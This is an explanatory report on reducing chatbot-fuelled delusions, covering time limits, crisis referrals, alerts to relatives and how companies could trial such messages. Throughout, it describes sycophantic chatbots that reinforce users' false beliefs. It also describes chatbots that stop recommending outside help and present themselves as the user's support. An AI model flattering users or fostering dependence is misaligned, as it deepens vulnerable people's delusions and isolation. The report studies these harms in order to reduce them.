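These trials show that people can change their behaviour, but none tested whether people became less sure of something false. The Danish questionnaires covered teenagers' feelings and social media use, but not their beliefs about the world. Allcott and colleagues did measure one belief, people's predictions of their own future screen time, but a chatbot is unlikely to need to correct it.

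The most likely benefit of spending less time with a chatbot is that a belief would grow more slowly. Suppose Martin exchanges ten messages a day with a sycophantic chatbot and would reach 99% certainty after 100 exchanges. If a time limit cut his use by 36%, as the six-second wait did in Denmark, he would reach that certainty in about 16 days instead of ten. In Chandra and colleagues' model, spreading the 100 exchanges over more days would not make him less certain at the end. The delay also assumes that he cuts all his conversations equally, but he might stop asking the chatbot for recipes and keep talking about the neighbours.

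There is less reason to expect a time limit to weaken a belief that has already formed, because a false belief can survive without new arguments every day. Martin could spend the time he saved watching the porch lights from his window. Brooks describes people in a similar position, who no longer need ChatGPT to see their delusion everywhere.

The best argument for time limits is that some beliefs may depend on constant reinforcement, as they do in Ghosh and colleagues' equations. Less time chatting could also reduce preoccupation, the share of the day that a belief takes up, even if conviction stayed the same. Someone who thinks about a conspiracy for one hour a day instead of ten is more likely to keep a job and sleep. These effects are plausible, but a trial would have to ask people how certain they are, as well as record how long they chat, to detect them.

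## What is known about referring people to human help

A referral is meant to bring in someone who can question the user's belief, whereas a time limit can leave the user alone with it. For a referral to work, the chatbot has to show it, the user has to read it, accept it and act on it, someone has to answer, and the conversation has to help. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, only 26% of referrals would lead to help. Nearly all the evidence on referrals concerns suicidal thoughts. Referring people with delusions is probably harder, because they may not think they need help.

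### From the screen to the phone

When someone plainly mentions suicide, chatbots now almost always refer them to outside help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line.

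Search engines have shown similar messages for longer, often as a helpline box above the results. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites reports that these boxes have sometimes increased calls by 10%. But the boxes don't appear for every relevant search, and eye-tracking research has found that people tend to ignore anything that looks like a banner.

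Onie and colleagues also bought Google advertisements that directed Americans searching for suicide-related terms to the national helpline. Google showed the advertisements 16,505 times. People clicked on them 4.02% of the time, and 101 calls followed, or 0.61% of showings, about five times the usual success rate for search advertising. Some searchers were presumably students or worried relatives, so the rate among people in danger could be higher.

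A second campaign, in Australia, sent people to a website with personal stories as well as helplines. People clicked 6.3% of the time when they had searched for help and 3.5% of the time when their search expressed a wish to die. People already looking for help were the easiest to refer, but someone in a delusional spiral may not be looking for it.

### Asking what stands in the way

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short exchange makes people more likely to use crisis services. The trial took place on Koko, an app where users help each other with stressful problems. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all saw a list of crisis services.

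The treatment group also had to say how likely they were to use the list, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of common obstacles and read a few sentences about each. They most often chose "I just want to chat" (53.1%) and not wanting the police called (42.5%). People who chose the second read that emergency services get involved in fewer than 1% of cases.

When Koko asked several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had tried one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a difference of about 9 percentage points (interval roughly 2 to 17). Only 41.3% of participants answered. If everyone else had tried none of the services, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Nobody checked the answers against helpline records, and people who had just read reasons to call may have been more inclined to say they had. Morris is also a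 co-founder of Koko.

Two later trials tested similar exchanges. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, compared a one-minute exchange with showing only the 988 crisis number, and again relied on self-reports. Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recorded clicks instead. The 1,222 participants were visitors to the Dutch helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to make contact. All named an obstacle to contacting the helpline, then half read a reply tailored to that obstacle and the others read general advice. About 63% of participants finished.

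| Trial | Measure | With the exchange or tailored reply | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Said they had used a service | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Said they had used the resources provided | 78.0% | 38.6% |
| Van der Burgt | Clicked the link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |

The Dutch result is compatible with anything from a drop in clicks of about 9 points to a rise of 4, so a benefit as large as Koko's is unlikely. But people who read the tailored reply rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 compared with 2.55 on a five-point scale). Everyone in the Dutch trial also had to think about obstacles, which may have helped both of its groups, whereas on Koko only the treatment group had to do so.

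Fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch helpline's usual self-test go on to its contact page. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of each group clicked through to the helpline. A plain choice may therefore lead more people to a helpline than a persuasive paragraph does, though the comparison is rough because the trial's participants had volunteered for a study.

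### Whether the call helps

None of these trials recorded how often someone answered. People who do get through mostly value the call. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

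There was no control group, and counsellors didn't invite callers who needed emergency services. Some callers also refused or couldn't be reached, so the interviews cover only a little over half of those approached. In an earlier evaluation that Gould and colleagues cite, 43.2% of callers had suicidal thoughts again in the following weeks. A chatbot user might prefer to type, but the ratings for the lifeline's chat service were lower, with two-thirds of suicidal users calling it helpful.

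People referred to a crisis line are often then referred to other care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, describes one study in which 44% of the callers who were referred to mental health care used it. This matters for delusions because a single call is unlikely to resolve them.

### How people react to a chatbot's referral

AI companies don't appear to have published how often users follow a chatbot's referral. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, although some chatbots had kept suggesting one. One person became frustrated by the repeated suggestion and went to sleep without calling. But 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative, so a referral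 to someone the user knows may be more promising than a hotline number. The sample was small, everyone in it had chosen to use a chatbot, and over half had never tried a helpline. The study did not examine delusions.

A referral can seem insulting when it doesn't fit what the user said. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. When one user remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a police visit. A third was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right. He lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

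The professionals generally favoured referring people anyway, because nobody can predict how a distressed user will interpret a chatbot's other replies. One acknowledged that giving only a number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them", and suggested asking which of two services the person would rather use. These interviews can't show how common each reaction is, particularly because Tang and colleagues drew many of their examples from online complaints. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* (2022) also warns that websites referring people to in-person treatment could increase active suicidal intent, and calls for large randomised trials to test this.

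Many users will refuse the first referral, and chatbots differ widely in how long they keep recommending help. In Nepal and colleagues' test, the simulated user declined help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five product lines with two tested versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

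However, a chatbot's persistence is a poor measure of how well it cares for the user. After a refusal, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2.0% of replies. When the user changed the subject, Claude returned to the referral in 76% of conversations. But chatbots that stopped referring sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make an isolated person less likely to call anyone else. Only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was preventing the user from seeking it, so chatbots rarely try the approach that helped on Koko. The test had no real users, so it can't show which response leads more people to get help.

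### People who see nothing wrong

People with suicidal thoughts may not want to call for help, but they usually know they are suffering. Someone with a delusion may be terrified of the neighbours or thrilled by a discovery, and think that reaction is reasonable. In a study of 412 American psychiatric patients, Amador and colleagues (1994) found that nearly 60% of those with schizophrenia were moderately or severely unaware of having a mental disorder. People whose harmful beliefs are escalating but who have no such illness may have more insight.

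When Jaroszewski and colleagues analysed 245 users' reasons for avoiding crisis services, 13% said they weren't in danger or could manage alone. The Koko exchange deliberately left this reason out because the researchers couldn't tell whether these users were mistaken, and worried that contradicting them would seem dismissive. The Dutch trial did address a similar obstacle, the belief that one's problems aren't serious enough. It was the most common answer, but the trial's tailored replies did not increase clicks overall.

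A referral might work better if it addressed a problem the user already recognises. Martin would probably ignore advice to see someone about a delusion, but he might see a doctor about how little he has slept since he started watching the porch lights. Researchers have not yet tested this kind of referral in a chatbot.

Waiting for people to recognize that they are ill can be harmful. Marshall and colleagues (2005) pooled studies of first psychotic episodes and found that people who had gone untreated for longer tended to be doing worse after six and twelve months. Delay may not be the only cause, since an illness that develops slowly is harder to notice and may also be harder to treat.

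A Norwegian programme called TIPS reduced this delay partly by informing the people around the patient. It advertised the early signs of psychosis to the public, trained teachers and family doctors, and ran teams that anyone could phone, including parents. Melle and colleagues (2004) reported that the typical patient in the TIPS area had gone untreated for 5 weeks, compared with 16 weeks in areas without the programme. After the advertising stopped, the typical delay in the TIPS area rose to 15 weeks, although the teams were still working (Joa and colleagues, 2008). These comparisons were not randomised. In a randomised trial in London, Power and colleagues (2007) found that training family doctors led to more direct referrals but did not shorten the overall delay.

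An AI company could similarly help relatives who ask its chatbot for advice. Of the 1,580 Koko users whose posts suggested a crisis, 264 said they were writing about someone else. If Martin's sister asked a chatbot about his behaviour, it could tell her how to raise the subject without attacking his belief and where to find a local service for early psychosis. She could call the service even if Martin didn't agree that he was ill.

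### Alerting someone else

If OpenAI extended the alerts in its Trusted Contact feature from self-harm to dangerous delusions, relatives could learn that a user needed help even if the user didn't recognise the delusion. There seems to be no trial of such alerts. The closest evidence is an evaluation, cited by Gould and colleagues, of crisis counsellors who phoned suicidal callers back. Of the callers interviewed, 80% said this follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. But these callers had already asked for help, and the evaluation again had no control group.

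False alarms would be a serious problem. Koko's software detected 64% of posts that signalled a crisis and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. If an equally accurate detector monitored 100,000 chatbot users, including 100 whose beliefs were escalating dangerously, it would correctly flag 64 people and wrongly flag about 2,000. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms before anyone received an alert, but they would have to read about 32 people's private conversations for each real case they found.

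988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* advises people who run online communities to call 911 if they believe someone is at imminent risk of suicide, because local emergency services can reach the person fastest. Defenders of this approach can argue that a life matters more than privacy. If Martin writes that he is taking a knife next door, his neighbours, who never agreed to the chatbot's privacy policy, also have a claim to protection.

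Critics reply that emergency responses can themselves cause harm. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that the hotline violates consent and compromises safety, and objects to location tracking, police involvement and forced hospitalisation. Koko's figure of fewer than 1% may reassure the average caller, but the risk is presumably higher for someone in acute danger. The lifeline's high satisfaction ratings aren't evidence against this criticism either, because the study left out callers who needed emergency services.

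Alerts may also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot. A clinician told Tang and colleagues that clients are often upset when she has to report a suicide risk, and may tell her nothing more. She can try to repair the relationship afterwards, which she doubted an AI could do. American law is also unclear about social-media platforms' responsibility for monitoring young users' mental health, according to *An Intervention Program for Youths* (2024).

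An alert poses another danger for someone who believes they are being watched, because it proves them partly right. If Martin's sister arrives because a company has read his messages, he may conclude that she and the chatbot are part of the plot, and a police car outside would convince him even more. No study has measured how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to alert a relative rather than the police when nobody is in immediate danger.

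Getting consent in advance could reduce the risk. Another clinician in Tang and colleagues' study tells all her patients at the start when she would have to break confidentiality. A chatbot could similarly ask new users whom it should contact, when, and what it may tell that person. This might not have helped Martin, who could have named his sister in January and come to suspect her by March.

A less intrusive chatbot could help Martin write to his sister and let him decide whether to send the message. He would control what she learns, and the company wouldn't have to contact anyone. But he would send the message only if he still trusted her enough.

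## How an AI company could test these interventions

No published trial seems to have randomised alerts to relatives, or any other message, among people whose false beliefs were already escalating. An AI company could run one more easily than a university, because it already has the users and controls what its chatbot shows them. But a bad message could frighten someone or strengthen their belief, so it makes sense to start where mistakes would do the least harm.

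| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether the message appears in time and whether the chatbot's later replies undermine it | Whether a person would be persuaded |
| Volunteers with a mild belief | Whether the message lowers conviction compared with no message | Whether it works on someone who is nearly certain |
| Randomised trial in the live product | Whether it changes what real users write and do there | What users think but don't write |
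| Follow-up by survey or clinical interview | Conviction, distress and behaviour outside the chat, weeks later | Anything about people who don't reply |

Developers of health apps already test interventions in stages. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* is a protocol for testing a version of the mental-health chatbot Wysa for people with chronic pain. It describes a planned four-week trial with two groups and interviews with some participants, followed by a 12-week trial that randomises each person many times.

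### Simulated users

A company can have a language model play someone like Martin and run thousands of conversations overnight without risk to anyone. This is a good way to test the product itself, including whether the detector triggers a message after 20 turns or after 200, and whether the chatbot dismisses the warning when the user asks about it. Replaying excerpts from real spirals, as DelusionEval does, uses more realistic material, but the user can't react.

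Tests with simulated users are much less reliable for predicting whether a message would persuade real people. If the company instructs the simulated Martin never to give up his belief, every message will fail, and if it instructs him to be open-minded, most will succeed.

Without such instructions, simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and rated the service too highly. When the chatbot made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting.

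A simulated Martin might therefore thank the chatbot for a reality check that the real Martin would reject. The company can probably discard a prompt that fails to persuade even a cooperative simulated user, but success in simulation only justifies testing the prompt on people.

A thousand simulated users may also behave like far fewer different people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models' answers to psychiatric questionnaires with those of real respondents who had the same total scores, and found that the models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. Among high scorers on a standard depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, while 47–62% of real people did. Running more simulations would not solve this, because simulated patients can differ only in their descriptions and in the randomness of their answers. Giving the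 models real people's symptom profiles restored half to two-thirds of the variation in interviews. None of the questionnaires measured delusions, but a company could similarly base its simulated users on chat logs volunteered by people who have been through spirals.

Experts can help a company choose a simulator. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety test with simulated teenagers, had clinicians compare several models for realism without knowing which was which. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients. They flagged errors in 4 of 30 interviews when the model had a structured profile and in 16 of 30 when it had only the raw case.

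However, even the most realistic of several simulators may be unlike a real user. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that there is no clear standard of realism, since clinicians may have therapy transcripts in mind, while people write to chatbots much more directly. In early tests for the same project (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025), clinicians found the simulated users highly realistic, but the automated judge graded the chatbot's replies more leniently than the clinicians did. A company therefore has to check its automated judge as well as its simulator.

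*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more optimistically that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people, but it covers ordinary uses of AI assistants. Researchers who simulate psychiatric patients are more cautious. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes its simulated users, some of them with psychosis, as approximations of real patients, not calibrated copies. *SimAI* (2026), which tests whether chatbots validate delusions, makes its safety findings conditional on the simulator being valid.

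### Volunteers with a mild belief

The next stage needs a belief that is harmless, easy to measure and likely to grow when a chatbot agrees with it, such as a person's belief that their business idea is original. Volunteers could rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that nobody has had the idea before, then discuss it with an agreeable chatbot several times over two weeks. The software would then randomly assign each person a reality-check prompt, a break or no intervention. Volunteers would rate their certainty again immediately afterwards and a month later. Because the experiment would inflate some people's confidence, everyone should receive a frank assessment of their idea at the end.

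Detecting a difference of d standard deviations in a rating like this takes about 15.7/d² people per group, or about 392 for d = 0.2. If people's first and last ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating reduces this to about 200. Human coders should also confirm that the chatbot was as agreeable as planned, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did for the manipulative replies in their experiment.

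A prompt that leaves these volunteers just as confident as before is unlikely to work on someone who is 99% sure. But a message quoting flattering things chatbots have told other people, for example, might have little effect on a volunteer and still shock someone who has heard the same words for weeks.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI has already taken part in a longer trial of its product. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free). Participants completed weekly questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and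 problematic use of it.

The trial shows that a company and a university can preregister a month-long experiment, get ethics board approval, and collect chats and questionnaires with participants' consent. It didn't measure false beliefs or test warnings, breaks or referrals. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers didn't randomise time spent, so lonelier people may have chatted more.

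The participants averaged 5.3 minutes of chatbot use a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, while Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in Fang and colleagues' study completed it. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which was reasonable for their purposes. In a trial of session breaks, the same rule would remove people who had stopped chatting, and they may be the ones the breaks helped most. Such a trial should try to follow up every participant and analyse them in the group they were assigned to.

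OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* also describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group of people, so its effects might not show in averages across the whole platform. Those averages could also miss the benefit of a message that stopped a few hundred people's delusions from escalating.

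### Held-out groups and staged rollouts

The simplest test in the live product is to launch a message for everyone except a random held-out group, perhaps 1% of users, and compare the two groups over several months. This captures effects that build up slowly, such as users learning to ignore the message or leaving for a competitor.

In a staged rollout, the company releases the message to another random tenth of users each week and compares those who have it with those still waiting. Everyone eventually gets the message, which makes the design easier to defend, but the comparison ends when the final tenth receives it. The order has to be random because if the company started with Canada and a news story about AI delusions appeared there the same week, it couldn't separate the message's effect from the story's.

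With either design, the company should compare all users, whether or not the detector flags them, or randomise users at the moment they are flagged. Comparing only the conversations flagged after launch could make a helpful warning look harmful. If a behaviour warning leads mildly convinced users to stop discussing a belief, the detector will flag fewer of them, and the remaining flagged conversations will be the worst ones.

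### Randomising each moment

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person many times. *Micro-Randomized Trials*, by Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, describes the method using HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app is randomised to suggest some activity or not. This gives 210 randomised decisions per person, and the researchers can count the steps taken in the hour after each one.

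A chatbot version could work like this:

1. The detector looks for moments when, for example, more than half of the chatbot's last 40 replies have endorsed a false belief.
2. At each of these moments, the software randomly shows a reality-check prompt or nothing.
3. Coders rate the user's next 20 messages, or the app asks a few hours later how sure the user is.

*Personalizing digital mental health* is a precedent for asking people a follow-up question. In that trial, software chose each day whether to send people one of six kinds of therapy message or none, and three hours later it asked them to rate their mood.

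Researchers can also use the trial to measure habituation, by comparing the effect of the first message a person receives with that of the tenth. But an effect could shrink over time for another reason. If a message works, the people it helps may stop having flagged conversations, so later results would come increasingly from people it doesn't help.

The measured effect also depends on how often the trial sends messages. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, define it as the effect of departing once from the trial's own schedule. A message that works when shown at half of the eligible moments may work less well if the finished product shows it at all of them.

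A more serious problem is that a micro-randomised trial measures immediate effects. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, recommends other designs for questions about outcomes months later. Suppose a prompt on Monday permanently ends Martin's belief. On Tuesday, the software randomly assigns him no prompt and records a calm conversation, which counts in favour of showing nothing. The better the prompt works in the long run, the more it could improve the results recorded when it isn't shown.

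One solution is to run both kinds of trial at once. Bell, Garnett and colleagues did this in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (2023), which tested Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Every evening, they randomised whether each of 350 users got a notification, while 121 others got one every day and 98 never did. A notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app within an hour. This effect didn't change significantly over the 30 days, but the trial had fewer users than it needed to detect habituation. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how long people kept using the app.

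### How many users a trial needs

If the outcome is whether a belief escalates, this formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people whose beliefs escalate without the message, and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

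Suppose a company randomises all its users to detect a fall of a fifth in the share with signs of psychosis or mania, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.056%. It would need 7.84 × 0.00126 / 0.00014², or about 504,000 people per group. If it randomises only people whose conversations the detector has flagged, and 30% of those would otherwise escalate, it would need 7.84 × 0.3924 / 0.06², or about 855 people per group, to detect a fall of a fifth to 24%. The 30% is an assumption that the company would have to replace with its own figure.

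Errors by the detector or the coders increase these numbers, as the table shows.

| Who is randomised | Errors | Measured rate without and with the message | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | None | 0.07% and 0.056% | 504,000 |
| All users | Five in seven positive results are false | 0.07% and 0.066% | 6.7 million |
| Flagged users | None | 30% and 24% | 855 |
| Flagged users | Half the flags are false alarms, and none of those users escalate | 15% and 12% | 2,031 |
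| Flagged users | Coders miss 20% of escalations and wrongly report escalation in 10% of the others | 31% and 26.8% | 1,823 |

In the second row, the real rate falls by a fifth, but the measured rate falls by much less because false positives don't change. OpenAI, with more than 900 million weekly users, could still fill each group with less than 1% of them. A companion app with a million users couldn't run even the smallest trial of all users, which needs two groups of 504,000. But if its detector flagged 0.07% of users a week, it would find about 700 eligible people in the first week.

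Measuring the same person repeatedly can raise or lower the number of people needed. Suppose each flagged user has four flagged conversations, and the outcomes of one person's conversations correlate at 0.5. If the company assigns each person to one group for the whole trial, the four conversations provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The company would then need about 534 people per group, or nearly 1,070 in total. Treating the four conversations as if they came from four different people would make the result look more certain than it is.

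If the software instead shows each person the message in two of the four conversations, in random order, the company can compare the same person's conversations with and without it. About 214 people in total would then be enough, provided the message's effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) presents a sample-size calculator for micro-randomised trials, and Lin and Qian provide a formula for comparing several kinds of message when the outcome is yes or no.

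### What to measure

A company should choose one main outcome before the trial starts. The best candidate is how strongly users hold the false belief a month later, because this shows whether the belief itself has weakened. The other outcomes help explain the result.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction, preoccupation and distress | Questionnaire, with clinical interviews for some users | People who still hold the belief may not reply |
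| Delusional content in later messages | Coders who don't know the user's group | Users may hide the belief from the chatbot |
| Contact with other people | Ask whom the user has told and how they responded | A friend may share the belief |
| Return after a break | Time away and the topic of the next chat | Users may spend the break on the same belief |
| Switch to another chatbot | Ask, or have volunteers share their usage data | The other chatbot may disagree with the user |

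The company could use the Peters Delusions Inventory as the questionnaire. The 21-item version for the general public has questions about experiences such as feeling that there is a conspiracy against you. For each "yes", people rate from 1 to 5 how distressing the idea is, how much they think about it and how strongly they believe it. The fixed list could miss a belief particular to one user, such as having invented mathematics that breaks encryption, so the company should also ask users to describe their own belief and rate it on the same three scales.

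In an interview, a clinician can ask follow-up questions and notice when someone is playing down a belief. The clinician shouldn't know which group the person was in. Interviews are expensive, so the company could offer them to a random sample.

Missing survey replies can make a useless message look effective. Suppose one group of 1,000 people sees a message and another group of 1,000 doesn't, and 300 people in each group still hold a strong false belief afterward. In the group without the message, half of the believers and half of the others answer the survey, so 30% of the answers report a strong belief. In the group with the message, half of the others still answer, but the message annoys the believers and only 30% of them do. Strong believers then give 90 of the 440 answers, or about 20%, even though the message changed nobody's mind. Offering payment and several ways to reply would help,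 and the company should report response rates for each group.

Clicks and session length are much easier to collect, but either can improve while the user gets worse. The Drink Less notification was very effective at getting people to open the app but had no detectable effect on how long they kept using it. A user may click on a crisis line's number and never call. A shorter session could mean that Martin went to bed or that he took his theory to a more agreeable chatbot, while a longer one could mean that ChatGPT was talking him out of it. Even switching chatbots can be a good sign, since Brooks's spiral ended after he consulted Gemini.

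### Hiding the message from the coders

Coders who can see the intervention text know which group a conversation belongs to. If they hope the message works, they may read "I suppose you could be right" as doubt after a reality check but as politeness in a control conversation. The company should replace the message with a blank marker, put the same marker where the message would have appeared in control conversations, and remove any later mention of the message by the user or the chatbot. It can then ask coders to guess each conversation's group. If they do better than chance, the text still contains clues.

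Language models that label messages need the same precaution. Moore and colleagues' tool reads the three preceding messages along with the one it scores, so a reality-check prompt among them could affect the score. They designed the tool to describe spirals rather than detect them, so a company would have to validate it again for a trial.

### Consent and the control group

A company could ask users to consent to a trial in advance, when nothing seems to be wrong. Someone already deep in a delusion may be unable to weigh the risks, and fully explaining the trial to them would itself be a warning. The company would tell users that it tests safety messages, that some people won't see them, and that researchers may get in touch later. Users could leave the trial at any time.

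However, users who consent may not be typical. In the Drink Less trial, 40% of users refused consent, which was one reason Bell and colleagues recruited 598 people instead of the planned 2,000. People who agree to an AI company's research may also trust AI more, and Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI are easier to persuade.

For low-risk changes, such as two wordings of the same banner, an ethics board may reasonably waive individual consent. But US federal rules on human research mainly cover federally funded studies, so a company can often experiment on its own users without asking a board. In 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, without asking for their consent to the experiment. The journal that published the results in 2014 later added an expression of concern about consent.

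A company can justify withholding a message when nobody knows whether it helps, which is true of most messages it might test. But the software should always show a crisis line's number to someone who has just written about suicide, and the company should leave those moments out of the experiment. The company also can't withhold a legally required notice, though it can compare the required wording with a longer version.

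### Stopping early and publishing everything

An independent committee should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial. It should require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The company has to set the schedule of checks and the thresholds for stopping in advance, because someone who checks the data five times and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive, not 5%. A trial can also miss rare harms. If none of 855 people who see a message comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 285.

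Companies have reasons to withhold disappointing results. Meta never told the public how few teenagers used Instagram's break reminder. A company should therefore register the trial publicly and commit to a publication date before it knows the outcome. A clear null result would be useful, because other companies and legislators could stop relying on a message that doesn't work.

Independent researchers also need enough data to check the main result. In the trial with MIT, OpenAI removed identifying information before sharing the participants' conversations. Its analysis of 40 million interactions kept only the classifiers' labels, which protects privacy but prevents outsiders from checking whether the classifiers were right. For a trial of these messages, participants could agree to let approved researchers read their transcripts on a secure system that doesn't allow copying.

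### Whether to experiment on vulnerable users at all

Critics could object that a company should not experiment on people whose harmful beliefs are escalating. These people may not be able to protect their own interests, and the company earns money if they keep chatting. Someone in the control group could die after not seeing a message that would have helped. The research also requires extra monitoring, so strangers would be reading users' conversations, as some of those users may already believe.

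The reply is that launching an untested message is also an experiment on these people, but without a control group, consent or a rule for stopping. A message that entrenches delusions would reach everyone, and the company might never find out about the harm. If the company would otherwise launch the message for all users, a trial exposes fewer people to that risk.

This reply is convincing for messages that a company is ready to launch anyway. It doesn't justify making a chatbot more sycophantic towards people with delusions to see what happens, and Mehta and colleagues rule out inducing long delusional episodes for similar reasons. It also doesn't justify randomly alerting people's relatives, because an alert irreversibly reveals something private. A company should test those alerts only on people who agreed to them in advance and chose who would be told.
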